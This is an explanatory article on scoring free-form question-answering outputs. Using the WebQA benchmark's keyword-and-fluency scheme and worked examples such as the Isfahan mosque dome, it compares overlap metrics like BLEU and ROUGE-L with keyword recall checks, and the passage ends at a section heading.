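# Scoring Free-Form Answers for Fluency and Factual Accuracy with Keyword Checks

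## Free-form answers and the two questions asked of them

Question answering is the branch of computing that builds systems to answer questions asked in ordinary language. A free-form answer is one that the system writes in its own sentences, instead of picking it from a list of options or copying it from a document. Chatbots and voice assistants answer this way. To compare two such systems, or two versions of one, someone or something has to mark their answers. There can be thousands at a time, so a computer program usually does the marking.

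A free-form answer can be judged on whether it reads well and whether it is right. Some scoring methods give the writing a fluency score, check the facts by looking for required keywords, and then combine the two results into one number. Chang, Cao and colleagues (2021) proposed such a method in *WebQA* for the benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) of the same name.

### Why free-form answers are harder to mark

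Other answer formats are easy to score. On a multiple-choice test, a program compares the option the system picked with the correct one. In span extraction, where the system copies a stretch of words from a given passage, the program compares that stretch with the one a person marked beforehand.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, describe marking a response as deciding whether it belongs to the question's set of correct answers. If the set has only one member, comparing two strings is enough. But "The dome is blue", "It's blue" and "Blue tiles cover the dome" all answer the same question, and nobody can list every other sentence that would. Mathematical answers can also be written in many ways (one half is also 0.5 and 2/4), but a program can apply the rules of algebra to test whether two expressions are equal.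 There are no comparable rules for English paraphrase. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, similarly say that automatic scoring is much harder for generated text than for other language tasks because one input allows many valid outputs.

Multiple choice narrows the set of acceptable answers to one by listing it among wrong ones. This changes the task from producing an answer to recognising one. To test how often the right option can be picked from the options alone, Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model to choose without seeing the question. It reached 83% on TruthfulQA v2, a test about common misconceptions with two options per question, and 51% on MMMU-Pro, a ten-option test about images, where it saw neither the image nor the question. Both scores are far above guessing, but they don't measure how inflated a particular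 system's score is because, as Chandak and colleagues concede, a system that sees the question may not rely on such clues.

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found that work on question answering still relies heavily on exact comparison with a stored answer. This method is defensible for answers of a word or two, but not for whole sentences.

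### Fluency and accuracy

Fluency is how well a text reads, whether or not it is true. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, describe a fluent text as one that flows, so that the reader takes it in easily and without interruption. They distinguish fluency from grammaticality and readability. Grammaticality is only the absence of grammatical errors, and a sentence without errors can still be clumsy. Readability is about simplicity, meaning common words and short sentences, so a page of very short sentences with the same structure would be readable but not fluent.

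Researchers have used "fluency" to mean many things. Howcroft and colleagues reviewed 165 papers from 2000 to 2019 in which people had judged generated text, and found 15 senses of the word, including grammaticality, human-likeness and several mixtures. One definition that Belz and colleagues quote, from a 2020 paper, requires a text to accord "with the correct logic", which makes fluency depend partly on content. That is a problem for a method that scores writing and facts separately, because a wrong answer could lose marks for both.

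Raters for *LingGen* (2024), a system for controlling the linguistic features of generated text, scored each text from 1 to 5 for how smooth and natural it was. They were instructed to disregard factual correctness and completeness.

Accuracy is whether the answer given to the question is true. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) names fluency and correctness as the important criteria for question answering, and an answer can have either without the other. One WebQA question asks what a sculpted bust in the Baroque library in Prague is wearing on its head. A system that Chang and colleagues tested wrote that the bust "is wearing a helmet on its head". This is fluent but wrong, because the bust wears a wreath of flowers. If another system wrote "Wreath flowers bust head on wearing is", its answer would be accurate but not fluent enough for a voice assistant to read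 out.

### Completeness, precision and recall

Completeness is whether an answer includes everything it should, and an accurate answer can still be incomplete. Another WebQA question asks for the colours of a barbecue tent at a 2006 street festival, which were blue and white. The answer "The tent was blue" is accurate but leaves out white.

Two standard measures put numbers on this. Precision is the share of what the answer gives that is right, and recall is the share of what is right that the answer gives:

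- Precision = right items given ÷ all items given
- Recall = right items given ÷ all right items
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean. For example, if a question asks for the colours of the French flag, the correct items are "blue", "white" and "red".

| Colours the answer names | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
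| blue, white, red | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| blue | 1 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| blue, green | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.4 |
| twelve colours, including all three | 1/4 | 1 | 0.4 |

Naming only blue lowers recall, and adding green lowers precision as well. In the last row, a system that lists every colour it knows gets perfect recall. The ordinary average of its precision and recall would be 0.625, but its F1 is only 0.4 because F1 is the harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower of the two numbers.

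The same arithmetic works on facts instead of words. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) split long answers into single claims and measured precision as the share of claims that retrieved documents supported. For recall, they listed facts from the documents and measured the share that the answer covered. They tested six language models, mostly small ones from 2024 and 2025, and concluded that models do substantially better on precision than on recall. Their results support this on two of the three question sets. On one of those two, GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 33.4% and a recall of 7.2%. On the third set, half the models had higher recall than precision, so the pattern depends a good deal on the questions.

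Recall also has a limitation, because it does not penalize false additions. "The tent was blue" and "The tent was blue and green" both miss white and get a recall of one half, though the second also makes a false claim. To account for this difference, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, mark each answer against a checklist of required content. A point that the answer meets counts 1, a missing point counts 0, and a point that the answer contradicts counts −2, so that a cautious answer outranks a confidently wrong one. Their benchmark has 1,813 questions about everyday photographs, such as what a dish is and how a cook would prepare it. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 58.7%, but it may have had an advantage because it had drafted the questions and checklists, which human annotators then revised.

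WebQA requires much less. Its questions mostly have short answers, and its keyword check tests only for those. Anything else in a thorough reply does not raise the accuracy score.

### The WebQA benchmark

WebQA imitates a web search. In its main setting, the system receives a question and about 40 candidate sources, some text snippets and some images with descriptions. It has to pick out the relevant sources, combine their information, and write a complete sentence. The team behind WebQA, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, wanted sentences because voice assistants and conversational agents need them. The answers average 12.5 words, compared with between one and about two in four comparable datasets that the team lists.

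For the image half, crowdworkers saw six related pictures and wrote three questions with answers, each based on one or two of the pictures. The instructions ruled out simple facts, such as how many wheels a car has, and anything a text search could easily answer. For the text half, crowdworkers saw four snippets on related subjects and wrote questions that combined at least two. Two or three crowdworkers then checked each item. The team discarded the faulty ones, along with test questions on which people's answers agreed poorly. Removing those test questions suits a keyword check, which relies on each question having one settled answer.

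The result is about 34,000 questions for training, 5,000 for development and 7,500 for testing. One table in the paper implies nearly 37,000 for training, but the overall total of 46,766 in the supplement fits the lower figure. Each training question comes with one full-sentence answer written by a person. Each test question has several such reference answers, five according to the paper and between three and six according to the supplement. These give a system more than one acceptable wording to match, though nowhere near all of them.

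Each test question also has one keyword answer, such as "a dog" or "12 years". Annotators produced it by shortening the full-sentence answer to the fewest words that still answer the question.

In the supplement, Chang and colleagues reject the option of turning WebQA into a test where systems choose a keyword answer from a fixed list, calling it "an unnatural simplification". The image questions in the training set supply more than 5,000 different keywords, but a list of all of them would contain the right answer for only about 70% of the image questions in the test set.

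They also made the test set harder to pass by guessing. They split the questions about colours, shapes and numbers so that the most common answer in training would not also be the most common in the test. A system that has only learned which colour comes up most often should do badly.

### The dome of the Isfahan Royal Mosque

For example, one of the 228 colour questions in the test set is "What is the color of the dome of the Isfahan Royal Mosque?" The keyword answer is "blue". The system that Chang and colleagues tested wrote, "The color of the dome of the Isfahan Royal Mosque is white."

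They guess that the system either was not using the right part of the picture or had never properly connected colour words with what the colours look like. It had no trouble with the English. Eleven of the twelve words in its answer come straight from the question, and the last word, the only one it added, is wrong.

A person would spot that at a glance. WebQA's recipe has to get there by program, in three steps:

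1. Check the keywords. The program looks for "blue" in the system's sentence and finds "white", so the answer gets nothing for accuracy.
2. Score the fluency. A separate program rates the sentence as a piece of writing, with the human reference answers as its standard.
3. Combine the two. WebQA multiplies the scores, so a zero for accuracy makes the total zero however well the sentence reads.

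## Why string-overlap metrics misjudge generated answers

WebQA's keyword check looks for one word or phrase. Many other scoring programs use string-overlap metrics, which compare the system's whole answer with a reference answer and count the words they share. The four in common use are exact match, token F1, BLEU and ROUGE-L. They use only the answer and one or more references, and ignore the question, the picture and the source documents.

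Suppose the reference answer to the mosque question is "The dome of the Isfahan Royal Mosque is blue". One system writes the same sentence but ends it with "white", which is wrong. Another writes "It is blue", which is right.

### Exact match and token F1

Exact match is 1 if the answer is the same string as a reference and 0 otherwise. Before comparing them, the program converts both strings to lowercase, removes punctuation, and often drops the articles "a", "an" and "the". Both mosque answers get the same score, 0.

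Token F1 gives partial credit. A token is a unit of text, here a word. The program tidies the two strings in the same way, splits them into words and counts the words they share. A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in both. If the answer has *a* words, the reference has *r* and they share *m*, precision is *m*/*a*, recall is *m*/*r*, and their F1 simplifies to:

- Token F1 = 2*m* ÷ (*a* + *r*)

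Without articles, the reference has seven words: dome, of, Isfahan, Royal, Mosque, is, blue. The wrong answer, the "white" sentence, also has seven and shares six, so its F1 is 12/14, or 0.86. The correct answer, "It is blue", has three words and shares two, so its F1 is 4/10, or 0.40, less than half the wrong answer's score.

### BLEU

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed the metric of that name in 2002 for machine translation, as a quick and cheap stand-in for human judges. It counts n-grams, which are runs of *n* neighbouring words. "Royal Mosque" is a 2-gram and "the Isfahan Royal Mosque" a 4-gram. The calculation has four steps:

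1. List every 1-gram, 2-gram, 3-gram and 4-gram in the answer.
2. For each length *n*, work out *p*ₙ, the share of those n-grams that also occur in a reference. Each one counts at most as often as it occurs in a single reference, so "blue blue blue" gets 1/3 for its single words and not 3/3.
3. Take the geometric mean of the four shares.
4. Multiply by a brevity penalty, BP. Without it, the single word "blue" would have a perfect *p*₁.

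With *c* for the number of words in the answer and *r* for the number in the reference closest to it in length, the formula is:

- BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)
- BP = 1 if *c* > *r*, and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) if *c* ≤ *r*

BLEU normally keeps the articles, so the reference now has nine words. The "white" sentence has precisions of 8/9, 7/8, 6/7 and 5/6 for sequences of one to four words. Their product is 5/9, whose fourth root is 0.86. The sentence is as long as the reference, so there is no brevity penalty.

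"It is blue" gets 2/3 for single words, 1/2 for pairs and 0 for its only 3-gram, and it is too short to contain a 4-gram. Its BLEU is therefore 0. Programs that score single answers often avoid such zeros by smoothing, which adds a small amount to the counts. Even BLEU-1, which uses only single words, gives this answer just 0.09, because the brevity penalty for a three-word answer against a nine-word reference is e^(−2), or 0.14. Chang and colleagues mention BLEU-4's harsh treatment of sentences under four words when they explain why WebQA measures fluency differently.

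Papineni's team designed BLEU to pool n-gram counts over a whole test set before dividing, so one short sentence had little effect on the score. Computing BLEU separately for each answer removes that protection.

### ROUGE-L

ROUGE is a family of metrics for summaries and translations. The L stands for the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that list has *ℓ* words, then precision is *ℓ*/*a*, recall is *ℓ*/*r*, and the usual score is their F1:

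- ROUGE-L = 2*ℓ* ÷ (*a* + *r*)

This is the token F1 formula, except that shared words count only if they appear in the same order. The "white" sentence shares eight words with the reference in the same order, so it scores 16/18, or 0.89. "It is blue" shares two, "is blue", so it scores 4/12, or 0.33.

The table adds three more answers: the sentence that the WebQA system really wrote, a copy of the question, and a correct paraphrase.

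| Answer | Correct? | Token F1 | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dome of the Isfahan Royal Mosque is white | no | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| The color of the dome of the Isfahan Royal Mosque is white | no | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| What is the color of the dome of the Isfahan Royal Mosque | no | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| It is blue | yes | 0.40 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Blue tiles cover the dome | yes | 0.36 | 0 | 0.29 |

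Exact match is 0 in every row. On the other three metrics, every wrong answer scores higher than every right one, so no pass mark would accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones. For example, a mark low enough to pass "It is blue" would also pass the answer with the white dome.

### Where the errors come from

All four metrics give every word the same weight. "Blue" is the only word in the reference that answers the question, but it counts for no more than "of". If a system gets one word wrong in a sentence of *n* words, its token F1 is (*n* − 1)/*n*, which rises with length. In a twelve-word sentence, about average for WebQA, one wrong word still leaves 0.92. A system that replied to the same question with just the right word would get 2/13, or 0.15. (One later metric, KPQA, gives more weight to the words that carry the answer.)

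Apart from the words that give the requested fact, most of a full-sentence answer comes from the question. A system can therefore earn most of the score by repeating the question. Chang and colleagues say they did not use ordinary token F1 in WebQA because it rewards a copied question even when the colour or the count is wrong.

Paraphrase has the opposite effect. "Blue tiles cover the dome" loses marks for every word that isn't in the reference. A difference in spelling can be enough to lose marks. *LiteraryQA* (Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli, 2025) gives the example of a system that scored 0 on exact match and ROUGE-L because it named a character "Bêlit" where the references had "Belit".

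Adding more references helps only partly. Programs usually keep the score for the best-matching reference, so if "It is blue" were a second reference, that answer's score would rise to 1. The score for "It is white" would also rise, from 0.20 to 0.67 on token F1. The white-dome sentence would still score 0.86, and "Blue tiles cover the dome" would still score 0.36.

The longer an answer is, the less likely any reference is to come close to its wording. In *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering*, Buskila (2026) asked language models each question ten times. The settings kept randomness low, but 76% to 99% of each model's answers were still unique. A model that rarely repeats its own wording is unlikely to match a reference's. One model gave ten different answers when asked what afibrinogenemia, a rare bleeding disorder, is, and a second model graded them 0.95 out of 1 on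 average.

### Comparisons with human judgement before 2025

To find out how common these faults are in practice, Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation*, took 1,300 answers from models trained on three datasets. NarrativeQA has questions about the plots of books and films. SemEval-2018 Task 11 is a multiple-choice test about everyday situations, which the team made free-form by using the correct option as the reference. ROPES has questions about cause and effect whose answers are short spans, usually one of two possibilities.

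Two members of the team rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how closely its information matched the reference. They left out answers that were identical to the reference, since any metric scores those correctly. They then used Spearman's correlation to measure how closely each metric's ranking of the answers agreed with the ranking from the ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

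| Metric | NarrativeQA | SemEval | ROPES |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.62 | 0.44 | not tested |
| BLEU-4 | 0.56 | 0.44 | not tested |
| ROUGE-L | 0.71 | 0.57 | not tested |
| METEOR | 0.75 | 0.64 | not tested |
| Token F1 | not tested | not tested | 0.59 |

METEOR, an overlap metric that also accepts synonyms and words with the same stem, did best. All the metrics did worse on SemEval, where answers shared less wording with the source text. Chen and colleagues concluded that overlap metrics were passable for the datasets of the time but would limit harder datasets with freer answers.

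Their examples show both kinds of error. The question "Who comes to pick up the package the next day?" had the reference "drug dealers", and a model answered "two men". The two men in the story are the drug dealers, so the human rating was 5 out of 5, but ROUGE-L was 0. A ROPES question had the reference "tip B", and the model's answer, "tip A", got a human rating of 1 and a token F1 of 0.66. Counting both words would give an F1 of only 0.5, but deleting the "A" as an article would give the higher score, because the remaining word, "tip", has perfect precision.

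The same group followed up with *MOCHA* (Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2020), a collection of human correctness ratings for training better metrics. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues hired experts in seven fields to choose between pairs of long answers, and found that no existing metric predicted the experts' choices.

### Copied questions and ROUGE-L

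Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, tested how badly a system could answer and still score well on ROUGE-L. They used ELI5, a dataset of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Answers are about a paragraph long, and each question has about twelve reference answers on average. One fake system repeated the question five times, since longer outputs tend to score higher. Another returned the answer to a random, unrelated question.

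| Output | ROUGE-L (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Answer to a random other question | 16.2 |
| RAG, a published system | 16.1 |
| BART + DPR, a published system | 18.5 |
| The question, five times over | 20.0 |
| Longest human answer, scored against the other human answers | 21.2 |
| The team's own system | 24.4 |

These scores are from the validation set. On the hidden test set, repeating the question still scored higher than RAG (16.9 against 14.1) but slightly lower than BART + DPR (17.4).

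The bottom of the table is just as odd, because the team's own system outscored human writers on ROUGE-L. When Krishna and colleagues showed volunteers both answers to a question, the volunteers chose the human one 68% of the time and the system's 14%, and the rest were ties. The human writers scored low partly because people who reply on Reddit can read the earlier replies and often try to add something different. The volunteers, mostly computer science students, also found technical answers hard to check. But they reported that one of the two answers often went off topic, which is easy to notice, and ROUGE-L evidently did not lower the system's score enough for this.

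All of these results come from systems that are now several generations old. In principle, overlap could be more informative for newer systems, for example if they write more like the references.

### Results with newer systems

Bonomo and colleagues argue that the 2019 correlations made string-overlap metrics look better than they are, because the models of that time had a built-in mechanism for copying words from the source, so their answers resembled the references. They ran seven newer language models on 500 questions from LiteraryQA, their cleaned-up version of the book questions in NarrativeQA, and rated all 3,500 answers from 1 to 5.

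They compared the average scores of whole systems, whereas Chen's team compared scores for single answers, so the figures are not directly comparable. Exact match, token F1 and ROUGE-L all had a Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement between two rankings, of about 0.06. This means they put about 53% of the pairs of systems in the right order, barely better than chance. METEOR reached 0.44. With only seven systems, the uncertainty is large (for ROUGE-L, the 95% interval runs from −0.24 to 0.39), so the true agreement could be moderate, but the data don't support relying on it.

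Of the seven systems, NExtLong-8B had the highest ROUGE-L score and Claude 3.5 Haiku the second lowest. When a model grader (a language model that judges answers) scored the same test, Claude 3.5 Haiku came first and NExtLong-8B last.

Buskila's medical study found a similar conflict. Five small language models answered 100 consumer health questions ten times each, and none of the 5,000 answers matched its reference exactly. This was almost certain to happen because the models could write up to six sentences, but it means that exact match gives no information on such a task.

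The partial-credit metrics, token F1 and ROUGE-L, were misleading in places. On one of the two question sets, Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1-nano on token F1 (0.287 against 0.266) and ROUGE-L (0.172 against 0.165), though both gaps are within the margin of error. The model grader scored GPT-4.1-nano clearly higher (0.733 against 0.565). One question asked which genes cause hereditary multiple osteochondromas, a bone disease. GPT-4.1-nano named EXT1 and EXT2, as the reference did. MedGemma 1.5 4B wrongly named GNAS, an error that could matter to a patient, but got a higher token F1 (0.27 against 0.25) because its answer shared more of the reference's generic phrasing.

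Another recent result is weaker evidence, though its numbers look more dramatic. In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 11,515 questions posted on Reddit in September 2025. The models' average BLEU-4 scores ranged from 0.06% to 0.68%. Every model scored above 99% on a measure that turns each text into a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning and compares the lists. Krishnappa and colleagues conclude that the models preserved the meaning of the references and changed only the words.

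One reason to doubt this is that the references were summaries of whole discussion threads, written by a language model, while the tested models were told to answer directly in under 50 words. If a summary was three times as long as an answer, the brevity penalty alone would cut BLEU to 14% of its value, as with "It is blue". Another reason is that many of the questions had no single right answer. When the team used another model to check whether each answer followed from its reference or contradicted it, the result was neither in 86% to 90% of cases. Many answers therefore probably said something different from the reference, and the 99% may only reflect that this measure is high for almost any pair of texts. Buskila warns that such measures have a high floor. The study does establish that BLEU-4 has almost no range on questions like these, so it can't usefully grade the answers.

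### Short spans

Overlap metrics work acceptably when the answer is a short stretch of text from a passage. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) released over 100,000 questions of this kind in *SQuAD*. *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer* (2016) describes an early system for answering them and reports both exact match and token F1. The system has to use the passage's own words, so it has little room to paraphrase. Its answers also don't restate the question, so they can't gain credit for overlap that way.

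Partial credit also works sensibly here. If the marked span is "by brain scan (MRI)" and a system picks "brain scan", the answer is correct but its boundaries are wrong, and it gets a token F1 of 0.67. On SQuAD, people scored 86.8%, the SQuAD team's own model 51.0%, and a simple baseline 20%, so the metric ranked three very different skill levels in a believable order. Chen and colleagues likewise call F1 reasonable for many span datasets. ROPES was the exception, because its right and wrong answers share most of their words.

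### BLEU as a training reward

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also reports a result in BLEU's favour for long, free-form answers. The study used 889 cases in which a chatbot user had seen two answers to the same request and picked one. Strong language models wrote reference answers, and both of the user's options were scored against them with BLEU. The study then counted how often the user's pick scored higher, which guessing would get right half the time.

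| Method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Always pick the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from a very small model | 60.9% |
| BLEU, five references from strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

A reward model is a language model that developers train, at some expense, to predict which answers people like. (The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger one, which would make BLEU look closer still.)

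The team then used BLEU to train models. In this kind of training, a model writes several answers to a request, a program scores them, and the model shifts towards the ones that scored higher. Qwen2.5-7B's average result on four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6 with BLEU as the score and to 45.9 with the smaller reward model. With random scores it reached only 35.3. Two members of the team compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written each answer. One rated the BLEU-trained model at least as good as the reward-trained one in 67.5% of cases, and the other did so in 52.5%.

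This doesn't make BLEU a good test of accuracy, because it was used here to predict which answer a user liked, and that depends on format, language and level of detail as well as on facts. Chang, Kim and colleagues give the example of a request for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The better answer scored 0.18 and the other 0.10, because the better one contained the figure 6.1 and the two language headings. Many small matches like these add up over a long answer, whereas in WebQA one word usually determines whether the answer is correct.

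The references were also better suited to the task because they came from strong language models, whose phrasing and layout other chatbots tend to share. Agreement fell when the references were much longer than the answers, and it was poor on mathematics, where the same result can be written in many ways.

Finally, a training reward only has to rank answers to the same request. BLEU ranks two answers correctly if they differ only in the fact in question. For example, "The dome of the Isfahan Royal Mosque is blue" gets 1, and the version with "white" gets 0.86. One model's answers to the same request are likely to be this similar, and occasional wrong rankings can average out over thousands of examples. But a benchmark has to compare systems that phrase things differently and report how many questions each got right, and a score of 0.86 for a wrong answer is not useful for that.

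## How keyword checks score factual accuracy

String-overlap metrics give the white-dome sentence a high score because they count every word in it. A keyword check looks only for the word or phrase that answers the question. If the keyword is "blue", an answer containing it passes whether it is three words long or thirty.

Keyword checks mostly follow the same four steps:

1. Get the keyword answer. People write it, or take it from an existing dataset, sometimes with aliases such as "Kriseman" for "Rick Kriseman".
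2. Normalise both texts, so that differences such as capital letters don't prevent a match.
3. Look for the keyword answer in the system's answer.
4. Turn the result into a score, either all-or-nothing or a fraction.

### Normalising and matching

Normalisation rules differ between benchmarks. The script for SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the dataset by Rajpurkar and colleagues, applies the same rules as exact match, including the removal of articles. The rules in VisualQA's *Results Format Overview*, for a benchmark of questions about images, also convert number words to digits. They keep decimal points and apostrophes, and replace most other punctuation with a space instead of deleting it.

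| Original text | SQuAD 2.0 | VisualQA |
|---|---|---|
| The Dome | dome | dome |
| two domes | two domes | 2 domes |
| blue-and-white | blueandwhite | blue and white |
| 1.5 | 15 | 1.5 |
| girl's | girls | girl's |

These details can change a score. A system that writes "two" when the keyword answer is "2" gets credit under VisualQA's rules but not under SQuAD's.

The next choice is what counts as a match. A program can compare single words (tokens), whole phrases, or substrings, which are runs of characters anywhere in the text. Token matching ignores word order, so "York has a new mosque" contains both words of "New York". Phrase matching requires the words to be adjacent and in order. Substring matching also requires the right order but ignores word boundaries, so it would find "red" in "The dome is coloured blue" because "coloured" ends in "red".

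Substring matching finds "blue" in "blueandwhite", which token matching would miss. A published script called *run eli5 eval* uses substring matching. It normalises the system's answer and a list of accepted short answers, and returns "true" as soon as it finds any accepted answer in the system's answer.

### WebQA's rule

Chang and colleagues use two scoring rules in WebQA. For yes/no questions and questions about colours, shapes and numbers, the program computes F1 using only words in the answer domain, the closed set of words that could answer that type of question. For a colour question, it counts only colour words. For all other questions, it computes recall.

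With *c* for the words in the system's answer, *K* for the words in the keyword answer and *D* for the answer domain, accuracy is:

- Colour, shape, number and yes/no questions: Acc = F1(*c* ∩ *D*, *K* ∩ *D*)
- All other questions: Acc = number of words in both *c* and *K* ÷ number of words in *K*

The symbol ∩ means "the words in both". The table applies the first rule to the mosque question, where *K* is "blue", and also shows the score recall would have given.

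| Answer | Colour words kept | F1 (WebQA's score) | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The color of the dome of the Isfahan Royal Mosque is white | white | 0 | 0 |
| What is the color of the dome of the Isfahan Royal Mosque | none | 0 | 0 |
| It is blue | blue | 1 | 1 |
| Blue tiles cover the dome | blue | 1 | 1 |
| It is blue, white and green | blue, white, green | 0.5 | 1 |

The keyword check correctly scores the first four answers, which the overlap metrics scored in the wrong order. An answer that copies the question scores zero because the question contains no colour word. The paraphrase loses no points because the filter removes "tiles", "cover" and the rest before scoring.

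The last row shows why Chang and colleagues don't use recall for every question. Under recall, a system could answer every yes/no question with "yes and no" and get full marks. F1 also takes account of precision, so the extra words lower the score. Here, precision is 1/3 and recall is 1, which makes F1 0.5.

F1 reduces the reward for hedging but doesn't remove it. "Yes and no" has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67, while a system that guesses one of the two at random averages 0.5 if both are equally likely. With ten equally likely colours, one guess averages 0.1, while listing all ten always gets 2/11, or 0.18. A system that is usually right still scores higher by giving one answer, and in WebQA a strange list of colours may also lose marks for fluency.

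F1 would not work for the other questions because it needs an answer domain, which is a list of all possible answers. One question asks what animal is under the horses' legs in two paintings, and the keyword answer is "a dog". The tested system wrote a long, correct sentence beginning "A dog is underneath the horses legs". Without an answer domain, a program can't distinguish competing answers from harmless words. If it computed precision over every word in the sentence, the system would lose most of its marks for writing a full sentence, which is what WebQA asks for. Recall avoids this problem but doesn't penalize extra answers.

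An answer that gives both options may therefore get full marks on some questions. Another question asks whether the surface of a decorated egg in London is shiny or dull. The keyword answer is "dull", and the system wrote "shiny". If the program scores this question by recall, an answer containing both words gets full marks, as "yes and no" would have done.

Which rule applies depends on the question's category. According to the supplement by Chang and colleagues, a text-analysis algorithm assigned categories only to the image half of the dataset, so the text questions presumably all fall under recall.

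The paper also doesn't specify how to normalise the texts, and Chang and colleagues' website for the benchmark describes accuracy only as "keywords overlap". For the dog question, if the program keeps articles, "A cat is underneath the horses" contains one of the two words in "a dog" and gets 0.5. If it removes them, the same answer gets 0. Anyone who rewrites the check from the paper alone has to make such choices, so two versions could give the same system different scores.

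The annotation takes fairly little work. Annotators shorten one full-sentence answer for each of the 7,500 test questions and list the colours, shapes and other domain words once. They don't have to read the systems' answers.

### Questions with several correct answers

Unlike WebQA's test questions, many ordinary questions have more than one correct answer. *ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset of 6,316 ambiguous questions, such as "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" France had two rulers that year because of a revolution, so a good answer names both and explains why there were two. The human reference answers average 65 words.

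The questions came from an earlier dataset, AmbigQA, which lists the possible interpretations of each question with a keyword answer for each. Stelmakh and colleagues use these in a score called STR-EM, for "string exact match":

- STR-EM for one question = keyword answers present in the system's answer ÷ interpretations of the question

The question "When did the US break away from England?" can refer to the vote for independence on July 2, 1776 or to the peace treaty signed on September 3, 1783. An answer that gives only the first date scores 0.5. A system's score is its average over all questions.

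ASQA reused the keyword answers from AmbigQA, but not all of them were reliable. Twenty-seven annotators wrote ASQA's long answers after training with practice questions, a video session and a five-question exam. They raised concerns about the listed interpretations for 474 of 6,790 questions (7%). Some of these concerns may have been misunderstandings, but ASQA dropped all 474 questions.

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, use the same check on 1,000 ASQA questions and call it exact match recall. The check is part of ALCE, a benchmark that also tests whether systems cite sources properly. It looks for each keyword answer as an exact substring. ChatGPT scored 40.4% when given five retrieved passages, and GPT-4 scored 41.3%.

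ALCE also includes QAMPARI, a set of questions whose answers are lists, such as the films that Gong Li has acted in. A complete list could be very long, and Gao and colleagues reason that users often want only a few examples, so they use recall-5, which counts recall as 100% once a system has given five correct items. If the stored list had 20 films and a system named five of them, its ordinary recall would be 25% and its recall-5 would be 100%. Recall-5 needs no annotation beyond the existing list.

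Because QAMPARI systems answer with a bare list, a program can also measure precision by checking each item against the stored list. Gao and colleagues report precision separately from recall-5, and the two can move in opposite directions. When ChatGPT answered from memory, its recall-5 was 32.9% and its precision was 19.8%. With five retrieved passages, its recall-5 fell to 20.8%, while its precision rose slightly, also to 20.8%.

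ELI5, a third dataset in ALCE, has no keyword answers, so Gao and colleagues have one language model extract claims from the reference answer and another check the scored answer for them.

They also asked people to rate how useful the answers were, from 1 to 5. On ASQA, the rated systems all averaged between 3.7 and 3.9, although exact match recall was 40.4% for ChatGPT and 31.9% for Vicuna-13B, a smaller model. These ratings neither confirm nor refute the keyword check, because the raters were judging usefulness. Gao and colleagues note that nearly all the answers were fluent and on topic, even when their factual correctness differed.

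A more flexible version handles questions that have several required parts and several acceptable ways of stating them. Hildebrand, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *FATHOMS-RAG*, call it phrase-level recall. They use it to test systems that look up documents before they answer. For each question, a person writes one or more acceptable answers, each as a set of required phrases. The program then works out:

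- Score against one acceptable answer = required phrases found ÷ required phrases
- Final score = the highest of these scores

Suppose the question asks for the colours of the French flag, and the acceptable answers are {blue, white, red} and {bleu, blanc, rouge}. "It is blue, white and green" contains two of the three phrases in the first set and none in the second, so it scores 2/3. The phrases can appear in any order with any text between them. Because each set is scored separately, a system can't get full marks by combining half of one acceptable answer with half of another.

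Someone has to think of the variants in advance. Hildebrand and colleagues did this by hand for 93 questions about eight research papers, and many of the questions require reading a table or an image. Writing variants by hand is practical for a small test but would be a lot of work for one the size of WebQA. Hildebrand and colleagues acknowledge that exact phrase matching may also give too little credit to correct answers that are worded differently.

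An outside reviewer checked the program's scores for 48 answers, three from each of 16 systems. The reviewer saw each answer with the correct answer and the program's score, and rated their agreement with the score from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.62. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because there was only one reviewer, and seeing the program's score first may have made them more inclined to agree with it.

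If a system states an answer as fact and gets less than full phrase-level recall, the program in FATHOMS-RAG also labels the answer a hallucination, meaning a false statement presented as true. The French flag answer above deserves this label, but the incomplete answer "blue and white" would get it too, even though nothing in it is false.

### Extracting the answer with a reading model

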